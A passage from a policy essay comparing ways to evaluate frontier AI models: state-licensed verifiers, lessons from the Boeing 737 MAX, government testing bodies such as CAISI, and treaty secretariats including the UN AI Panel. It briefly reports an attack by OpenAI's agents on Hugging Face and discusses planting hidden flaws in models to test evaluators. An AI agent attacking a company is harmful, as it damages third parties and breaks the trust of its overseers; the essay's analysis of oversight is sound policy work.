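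California may soon close its own gap. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the register of auditors by December 2027. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory standards and independent verification throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences if they lacked independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that verifiers would turn the state's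 standards into tests and give regulators their findings without redactions. Unredacted findings would correct the main weakness in SB 813's reporting rules. Wiblin pointed out a few weeks later, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, that none of these recommendations was yet law and that the legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

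Aviation is a long-running test of whether a regulator can leave technical checks to others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let people outside government certify parts of aircraft on its behalf. A manufacturer first submits plans stating which safety rules apply to a new design and how it will show compliance. The FAA decides which compliance checks to do itself and which to delegate. For delegated checks, the manufacturer's engineers produce the tests and calculations, and other employees of the company decide on the FAA's behalf whether the results comply. Government staff supervise this work and can take a check back. Under the system in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing itself appointed the employees who acted for the FAA.

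Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to flight at low speed.

In a 2020 timeline of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general recorded that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a 2021 report, the inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, until after the first crash. The FAA had the legal power to examine the software much more closely, but its staff did not know enough about it to realise that they should.

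The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator supervised it properly. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees held delegated authority.

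The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that information also failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to the committee's final report of 2020, some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the session but did not tell the agency. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists. Expertise on the regulator's staff therefore helps only if managers are prepared to act on it.

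Defenders of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. Between a commuter crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and the first MAX crash, accidents on US airlines killed one passenger, although manufacturers' employees had done much of the certification work for the aircraft in service. After the MAX crashes, the transportation secretary appointed a special committee, which reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue with improvements. Congress largely agreed, and in December 2020 it passed a law that kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over the people who hold delegated authority.

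This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very high safety, but weaker evidence that delegation causes it, because pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident also keep passengers alive. AI developers have no comparable record, and their products change much faster than airliners.

Supporters of licensed evaluators can also object to the comparison because Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, while a licensed AI evaluator would not work for the developer. That independence should make it easier for an evaluator to report a result like the one from the simulator, though less so if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. It does not help with the failure the Joint Authorities Technical Review described. Officials who do not understand a system cannot tell which parts need a closer look, whoever carries out the checks. The FAA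 had far more engineers and experience than any state agency that licenses AI evaluators is likely to have soon.

### Whether the dependence only moves

A body that licenses evaluators needs the expertise to judge whether their methods work, notice when the quality of their work drops and decide when a mistake is serious enough to justify revoking their licence. A body without that expertise will depend on evaluators instead of developers, and indirectly on whatever the evaluators depend on.

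Evaluators often need developers' help. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A law guaranteeing access would weaken METR's incentive to stay on good terms with developers, but it would not by itself give evaluators the computing power or the knowledge of unreleased models that they now get from developers.

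The shortage of evaluators also weakens the threat to withdraw a licence, because a regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw only work that it or someone else can take over. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as small and closely connected with the developers' staff, with similar training and ideas about which risks matter. If a state has licensed three evaluators and the law requires every large developer to use one, removing the largest could leave companies unable to comply, so officials would be tempted to ask for improvements instead. The FAA was in a similar position after the crashes, when it took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, which its own inspectors could do, but left the company with most of its delegated authority.

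Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to inspect some evaluations but carry out none itself, so that it never has to judge its own work. But a body whose staff never test models may struggle to recruit good engineers or keep their skills up to date. Other licensed evaluators would examine disputed findings, though they may share the first evaluator's blind spots. The auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would have its own specialists, but it would have to recruit them from the same small pool, and the government would still need a way to tell whether it was doing its job.

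Supporters have a good answer to part of this problem, because checking an evaluator can be easier than doing the evaluator's work. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the test's organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI evaluators, hidden among their ordinary work where possible. A licensing body could, for example, commission a model with a concealed flaw and see which evaluators found it. Officials could compare evaluators without understanding every method they used, because they would need to know only where the flaw was.

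Such tests would expose careless or incompetent evaluators, and a small office could afford to commission a few each year. The tests would be less useful against dangers that nobody yet knows how to build into a test model. An evaluator might find every planted flaw and still miss a new kind of behaviour in the next model, much as the FAA's staff missed the significance of MCAS. There are no agreed criteria yet for certifying AI evaluators, so the first licensing bodies will have to decide what a competent evaluator should be able to find while they are already issuing licences.

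## The argument for evaluations run by governments

Supporters of government testing doubt that officials can judge evaluations if they never run any themselves. They want public bodies to run the tests that determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The case for government-run evaluations is strongest where a mistake could kill many people and the evidence has to stay secret. Licensing evaluators works only if somebody notices when one does a poor job. Journalists, academics and rival evaluators cannot examine a test that draws on classified knowledge of weapons, and a disaster would expose the mistake too late. Supporters conclude that the evaluator should be a public body, which can use classified material, does not need the developer's next contract and answers to an elected government. Its staff would also learn from experience which results to distrust, so they could better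 judge evaluations done by others.

### How other industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems to work out which AI audits, including model evaluations, governments should carry out themselves. Eight of the systems are American and cover airliners, medical software, financial securities, company accounts, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

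Every audit has three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body, an outside expert it appoints, an auditor the company chooses, or the company's own staff can carry out each stage.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing when the product could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. They also do more where a few companies dominate the market, since there are fewer audits to carry out. At nuclear plants, for example, government staff and the operator both collect evidence on cybersecurity, and the government judges it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors, because a faulty radio does comparatively little harm and there are too many kinds of device for officials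 to test them all.

Stein and colleagues derive a procedure from these cases. A government first asks whether an audit is critical, and if it is, gives the work to a public body or an expert it appoints. If it is not, the government picks the type of auditor that already has, or could easily acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test is standard.

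Under this procedure, public bodies would run the tests of critical AI risks that require sensitive information and deep access to a model. In white-box tests, evaluators examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and in grey-box tests they have part of that access. Governance audits mostly involve reading documents about matters such as who is responsible for managing risks, and auditors in other industries have done similar work for years. Stein and colleagues would leave these audits to a private market under public supervision, along with most security audits and simple benchmark tests.

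How far this supports government testing depends on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry on up to seven factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, and company accounts and radio devices lowest at 1.43. They put advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could rank near the bottom of the list or above nuclear cybersecurity. The procedure can help a government that already believes the risks are grave, but it gives a sceptical one little reason to change its mind.

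The study also describes how industries arrange their audits but does not measure whether the arrangements work, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement. But a regulator can keep its formal authority over every stage and still leave most of the work to the company, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Who should build the tests

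Thurnherr and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, adapted this framework to the question of who should develop an evaluation. Their four arrangements range from a test that an institute builds alone to one that the developer builds, and they differ in more than cost and independence. An institute that works alone does nothing to help outside evaluators become established. If it works with contractors, it gains specialists and can still use classified material, but it has to coordinate the work. Grants allow several outside groups to try different methods and repeat one another's work. Officials have less control over quality when they give grants or when developers build the tests.

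To choose among these arrangements, a government first identifies who has the expertise, money, security clearances and model access needed to build the test. It then looks for a candidate that is quick, sufficiently independent and likely to produce a test that officials can verify. These aims can conflict. If a danger could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest.

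Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In one test, specialists with extensive access to the model try to get it to produce detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They may need classified information to design the test and recognise a dangerous answer. Under Stein and colleagues' procedure, this test is clearly critical, so government staff or government-appointed experts should run it and judge the results. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise conclude that a public body should develop the test in-house. Few outsiders could see the classified material, and the developer has a conflict of interest.

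Another test is a human uplift study on biological knowledge that is already public. It requires experts in biology but probably no classified information, and evaluators can often run it without special access to the model. They would need more access if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because malicious users could then retrain the model. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments pay several outside groups to develop such studies, and possibly require developers to build some that officials can verify.

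Stein and colleagues would be stricter about who runs the uplift study. By their reasoning, the developer should not choose the evaluator, because the possible harm is just as great and there is no standard method. This is compatible with the advice on development, since a university could design the study with a public grant and a government institute could supervise it and judge the data. Under both papers' advice, therefore, the secret test stays inside government and outsiders may help with the open one. The later paper builds on the earlier one, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

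### How governments could build capacity

Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and that a public body in a jurisdiction such as the US or EU could need hundreds. They took the number of audit staff at US public bodies in other industries and scaled it to the US generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024. Aviation's 1,800 staff gave an estimate of 600 to 900, and the 1,200 for medical devices gave 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity has 40 staff, but because the industry is small, the scaled estimate was 1,250 to 2,000. These estimates vary too much to set a precise budget. Stein and colleagues also warn that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

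They suggest paying for the work with a mix of public money and fees on industry. If the fee were fixed by law, testers would not earn more by reporting a favourable finding, whereas an evaluator working under contract might hope that one would lead to another contract. If the fee rose with developers' revenue, the testers' budget could grow with the industry. But a body that got most of its income from three or four companies might hesitate to do anything that would shrink one of them.

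Governments could also recruit experts temporarily. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Stein and colleagues propose a pool of accredited outside experts whom the government can call on quickly under standing contracts. A US bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would set up a similar arrangement at the federal cybersecurity agency, with specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

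Public computing power would help people outside the large developers build and practise tests. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, gives US researchers access to computing power, data and software. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the resource in law. Researchers could develop a test on an open model and later apply it to a closed one, as Stein and colleagues recommend. Computing power alone would not give them access to unreleased models.

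Countries that cannot afford any of this could share tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could develop and run the most critical evaluations for institutes elsewhere. A small country would get better tests than it could build alone, but it would have to trust a foreign government that may want to protect its own companies.

### Two proposals for CAISI

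The United States has a public testing office, CAISI, but no law establishes it. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has led two proposals to change the office's status.

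| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Funding authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| Legal footing | Established by law for five years | Established by law |
| Location | Stays in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| Role | Voluntary testing, with no regulatory power | Testing, and licensing of outside evaluators |
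| Special hiring | Up to 15 highly paid experts | Special authority to hire technical experts |
| Outcome | Passed committee in June 2026 | Split into 11 bills |

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text put to the committee in June, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST, according to Transformer. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports the funding in the draft, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the hiring and licensing powers.

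Each proposal only authorises a sum, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in committee, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

H.R. 9363 would make CAISI more secure without making its tests decisive. Developers would still choose whether to take part. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity concerned. Companies might share more on these terms, which is the benefit Coglianese and colleagues see in confidential contacts. But a regulator might be unable to act on a danger that CAISI had found. The bill does not make clear whether CAISI's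 own test results would count as information from the company. The bill would also give CAISI's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. The larger draft, published on 4 June, lost most Democrats' support because it would have overridden many state laws. Its sponsors divided it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

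Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November's elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that contains the draft's safety rules, and may go ahead without him. Any of these bills not passed by the end of Congress's term in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A stopgap measure keeps federal agencies at their current funding until 11 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

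### Recruiting testers

Governments struggle to hire the people who could run these tests. Kratsios told the House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Supporters can reply that a government needs only enough specialists for the most critical tests, and that some people will accept lower pay for unusual work. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

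H.R. 9363 would help a little by letting CAISI pay up to 15 experts more than ordinary government rates, with a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary. CAISI could still hire others at ordinary rates. If one threat can occupy a dozen auditors, 15 experts would make up little more than one team. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

Recruits from developers may also stay loyal to those companies. Someone on a short secondment has more reason to please the company than someone who has left it for good. A government can keep secondees away from their employer's models, but rival developers may object to showing unreleased models to a competitor's employee. Academics and staff on long appointments have weaker ties, though academics may know less about how the newest models work. Short secondments bring in expertise quickly, but they weaken the independence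 that is supposed to justify public testing.

An official's past work for an AI developer can also cause political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, so it is not evidence that Burns would have favoured the company.

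### Access and political control

A public tester with voluntary access depends on developers' goodwill, much as METR does. Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee public bodies access to models, security systems and facilities, and to private auditors' findings. A well-staffed institute could then check claims about unreleased models that it now has to accept. H.R. 9363 contains no such guarantee, so extra money would mainly help CAISI test released models and whatever else companies chose to show it.

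Political interference is a harder problem for supporters, because their case relies on the government body being accountable to the public. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. A government can also have its own reasons to want good results. H.R. 9363 would have CAISI both measure the risks of AI systems and support continued American leadership in AI, and these aims could conflict if CAISI's findings about a leading American model were damaging.

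Putting CAISI into law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. The law would do less to stop an administration from silencing CAISI, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director and publication would be optional. A stronger law could give the director a fixed term and require at least a public summary of each test. Some legislators have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. This might reduce the conflict between CAISI's aims, but a cabinet secretary would still control what it published.

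Testing by more than one government offers better protection. An order to CAISI does not bind UK AISI, whose findings appear in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models. Outside evaluators offer similar protection if they have enough access and are allowed to publish without the developer's consent.

### What supporters leave to outside evaluators

Even on this view, outside evaluators would do a large share of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget were cut, so they want public money to support several outside groups as well. They also suggest that institutes negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. This would make evaluators rely less on developers' contracts and let officials see which risks those contracts cover.

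The division of work can also change over time. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access to companies' information, which let them write more standard guidelines and gradually leave more of the auditing to private firms. A government might similarly run a new kind of AI test until people understand it well, then hand it over. It would still need enough skilled staff to notice when a new model made the standard test inadequate, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

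The estimate of hundreds of staff assumes an advanced economy that oversees an industry as large as America's. A small country with an office of twenty could perhaps run one or two demanding tests a year and would have to rely on others for the rest. The office would gain most by choosing tests where an error would be most serious and where nobody else could check the developer's results.

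## The argument that small treaty secretariats can rely on outside experts

Supporters of small treaty secretariats for international AI oversight argue that an office able to run only one or two tests a year might still do well if it makes good use of the people who run other tests. Scientists around the world would do the research, expert panels would assess it, and a secretariat of a few dozen people would organise the panels and draft decisions for governments to adopt. This would be cheap because the experts' employers already pay them. Governments that would never let an international body inspect their companies may still accept the conclusions of a panel that includes their own scientists.

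On this view, a secretariat gets its authority from knowing the subject and the treaty better than the delegates, and from a reputation for impartiality. It need not repeat the experts' work, because experts who disagree will expose one another's mistakes.

### The Ozone Secretariat

The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi is the best example. It serves the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When Bauer (2007) studied it in *The Ozone Secretariat*, it had eighteen staff, a budget of roughly $4 million a year and no power to compel anyone. It spent 85% to 90% of the money on conferences.

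Bauer nevertheless found that the secretariat had a noticeable influence, which he attributes mainly to its expertise and leadership. Countries had adopted four major amendments to the protocol, and not every country had ratified each one, so few national officials could keep track of which obligations applied to which country. Many officials, especially in developing countries, relied on the secretariat's advice. Its staff also drafted decisions for the member governments, and might include a clause asking the secretariat to monitor progress on some obligation. If nobody objected, the secretariat gained the right to ask about that progress at later meetings. A government that wanted the clause removed had to say so, which drew attention to the issue it wanted to avoid.

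Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the secretariat's own staff, who had reason to think well of their work. Bauer also gives other explanations for the treaty's success, including profitable substitutes for the banned chemicals and public fear of skin cancer. The expertise he describes is largely knowledge of the treaty and its politics. It did not give the secretariat control over the data, which governments collected and reported. The US government repeatedly withheld figures on its producers of methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry growers wanted to keep using, and a US court had to order it to disclose them.

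### The Montreal Protocol's expert panels

The protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. One panel now assesses the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has committees on particular uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Governments nominate the experts, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests.

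Many of the technology experts work in industry, because companies know best whether a substitute will work in a refrigerator or clean a circuit board. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, Edward Parson credits their committees with much of the treaty's success. The members came from companies with different interests. A chemical producer might want to keep selling an old solvent, while an electronics manufacturer might want to know what could replace it, and the maker of a substitute might want an early ban. Each had the knowledge to challenge the others' claims. Wagner thought regulators could use this kind of rivalry to counter one-sided information.

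Relying on outside experts works less well when the people with the knowledge all want the same outcome. Governments usually decide on exemptions for "critical uses" of methyl bromide after the technology panel has made a recommendation, but much of the evidence about whether growers can manage without the chemical comes from growers and the governments applying for exemptions. The panel can question an application, but it has no farms where it can test the alternatives.

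The treaty also benefits from evidence that neither companies nor governments can easily control, because anyone with the right instruments can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Independent scientists had used atmospheric measurements to find a problem that the secretariat could not have found in the national reports.

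### Influence through outside allies

Other secretariats have gained influence by working with companies, charities and cities as well as scientists. Political scientists call this orchestration. An international body with little power of its own supports or coordinates outside groups, which then put pressure on governments.

The UN climate secretariat launched the Momentum for Change campaign in 2011 to publicise and reward successful climate projects. The secretariat's regular budget would not have covered the campaign, so it raised money from private partners, which made it hard for governments to object. In 2014 it joined the Peruvian and French governments and the UN Secretary-General's office in the Lima–Paris Action Agenda, which collected climate pledges from companies, cities and other groups before the Paris climate conference. The biodiversity secretariat has worked with research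 institutes and businesses on public databases on environmental problems and solutions.

These examples support the claim that a small secretariat can do more than its formal powers suggest, but they are weaker evidence that it can judge what outsiders tell it. A secretariat may gain allies without being able to check their figures, and it may hesitate to criticise the companies that pay for its campaigns.

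### When project developers supply the evidence

The climate secretariat also helped run a scheme in which people who profited from the scheme supplied the evidence. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and richer countries could use the credits to meet their own targets. A wind farm, for example, earned credits for the coal power it replaced, but only if nobody would have built the wind farm without the credits.

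The project developer estimated what emissions would have been without the project. An accredited auditing firm, which the developer chose and paid, checked the estimate. The CDM's Executive Board then registered the project automatically after eight weeks, unless a country involved or three members of the Board asked for a review. Once the project was running, the developer measured its emissions, an auditor verified the figures and the Board issued the credits. The secretariat's staff examined the paperwork for the Board. Fees from the scheme paid for this work, including a charge of 10 or 20 US cents on each credit, so fee income rose as the Board issued more credits.

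Nobody in these transactions had much reason to object to an inflated estimate. The seller received more credits, the buyer got them more cheaply and the auditor kept a client. *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), a review for the European Commission by Martin Cames and colleagues, found that 85% of the projects analysed had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were both additional and not overestimated. The auditors' incentives were only part of the problem, since even an honest auditor cannot observe what would have happened without a project.

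The Board and the secretariat had some means of checking the auditors. In November 2008 the Board suspended Det Norske Veritas, one of the largest auditors, after a spot check, and in 2009 it suspended another, SGS. Outsiders also caught mistakes because project reports were public. In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch used the reports of refrigerant factories to argue that some were making more of a powerful greenhouse gas, HFC-23, to earn credits for destroying it. The Board tightened the rules the following year, but by then these factories had earned about half of all the credits issued.

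### When mining contractors supply the evidence

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the seabed outside national waters. It has a secretariat of about fifty people and about thirty contracts with companies and governments exploring for minerals. The standard terms of these contracts require each contractor to report to the Authority every year and to collect baseline environmental data on its area, so that any damage from mining can be measured later.

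The Authority has no research ship, and much of the seabed in question lies four kilometres or more below the surface, so it learns about many of these areas mainly from the organisations that hope to mine them. Its Legal and Technical Commission, made up of experts whom governments nominate, reviews the contractors' reports, mostly in closed meetings. The contracts allow the Authority to send inspectors aboard a contractor's ship, but the contractor still chooses where and when to sample. Contractors pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, and member states provide most of the rest of the budget.

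Muriel Rabone and colleagues examined the Authority's public database, DeepData, in a 2023 review in the journal *Database*. They found many duplicated datasets, no unique identifiers for records and serious problems with species names, but also that the data had improved considerably since the Authority began publishing it through a global ocean database in 2021. The faults suggest poor management more than any attempt to mislead, but they would make a contractor's omissions harder to notice.

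Independent data from the deep sea is expensive but possible to get. When the Belgian company GSR tested a mining vehicle in the Pacific in 2021, scientists from the research project MiningImpact monitored the effects from their own ship. The Authority benefited from this work, but the work depended on European governments choosing to pay for it.

### An agency that takes its own samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also starts with figures from others, because countries declare their own nuclear material. But its inspectors check the declarations and take their own samples of the material. They also wipe surfaces inside nuclear plants with cotton cloths, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency analyses samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, and sends some to approved laboratories in member states without telling them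 which country the samples came from.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated that there had been several operations, so North Korea might have more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could reject the declaration and explain why, even though it could not establish how much plutonium there was.

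The IAEA is a poor model for a cheap secretariat. Several hundred people work on its inspections, which member states fund mainly through compulsory contributions. Its independence also depends on access. Iran sharply reduced the agency's access in 2021, and the agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Laboratories and experts could not make up for the missed inspections.

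| Body | Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Who pays | What the secretariat can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone Secretariat | Governments, and scientists who measure the air | Expert panels | Mainly governments; employers often cover the experts' time | Whether reports are complete and consistent |
| CDM | Project developers | Auditors, then the Board and secretariat | Developers, through audit payments and fees | Paperwork and auditors' procedures |
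| Seabed Authority | Mainly mining contractors | Contractors' scientists, then an expert commission | Contractors for the surveys; states for most of the budget | Reports, and work on ships if it sends inspectors |
| IAEA | Governments, and the agency's inspectors | The agency's laboratories and approved partners | Mainly governments | Material and sites to which it has access |
| UN AI Panel | Developers, universities, nonprofits and governments | The Panel's 40 members | Three governments and a private fund | Published studies and their sources |

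### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but does not tell governments what to do. It must produce an annual report, may publish shorter briefs, and has no mandate to cover military uses. It has no power to demand information from developers and no laboratory for testing models.

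The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They come from every region, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. As on the ozone panels, some members have worked in the industry. Joëlle Barral has been a research director at Google DeepMind, and Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. All 40 serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source.

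The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 people in the Panel's secretariat, which the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, and three help with editing and drafting. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund associated with eBay's founder. According to the acknowledgements, the Panel could not have done its work without them.

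The members first met in March and wrote this first report over the next three months, during a three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. They published it on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those whose countries do not develop AI. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

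The Panel warns that developers largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concludes that without rigorous independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for this warning.

### The criticism of the Panel's independence

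A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the Panel had ignored its own warning about developers assessing themselves. According to the paper, the Panel based its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this.

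They also objected that the Panel had named its donors without saying how much each gave or on what conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database. They wanted a clear separation between the scientific work and the office that runs the secretariat, because the office has policy aims of its own. They recommended pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and an account of how the Panel weighs evidence and handles disagreement. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the Panel.

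The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly. Its report partly addresses the concern about the secretariat, because the three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. The members' promise not to take instructions does less to address conflicts of interest, since someone who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work for one, can keep that promise and still be biased.

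### Where the Panel's claims come from

Readers can use the references in the United Nations report to trace many of its claims about capabilities, some of which come directly from developers. The Panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code, which may speed up progress and make AI harder to control. Its only source for the figure is an April 2026 blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so the Panel is presenting one company's statement as a claim about developers in general.

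The Panel's account of AI's hacking abilities relies heavily on Anthropic. It cites Anthropic's announcement of a testing programme when it describes how an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. For the claim that security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month to 423 in April 2026, the Panel cites Mozilla, which makes Firefox and used Anthropic's model to find the flaws. It gives no source for the newest models' 83.1% score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws.

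Some of these claims are easier for outsiders to check than others. The people who maintain OpenBSD or Firefox can confirm a flaw themselves, whoever reports it. The CyberGym score would be much harder to confirm because the developers had restricted access to the models. A company has a reason to play down a model's danger, but it may also have a commercial reason to publicise the model's skill at hacking.

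The figures on general progress come mostly from outside organisations. The Panel takes scores on graduate-level science questions and difficult mathematics from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. OpenAI funded the mathematics test, FrontierMath, and has had access to most of its problems. Scores on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, come from Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months is based on work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The Panel's evidence on how further training makes models more persuasive comes from a study led by researchers at UK AISI, so government testing already supplies some of what the Panel needs.

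The same problem occurs outside the debate about the most advanced models. The Panel reports that a healthcare assistant in a national health app reached 93% accuracy in diagnosis, compared with 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". It cites a trade magazine article about a product of SberHealth, part of the Russian banking group Sber. The Panel does not name the product or the company in the text, so a health minister reading it would not know that the claim was about a commercial product.

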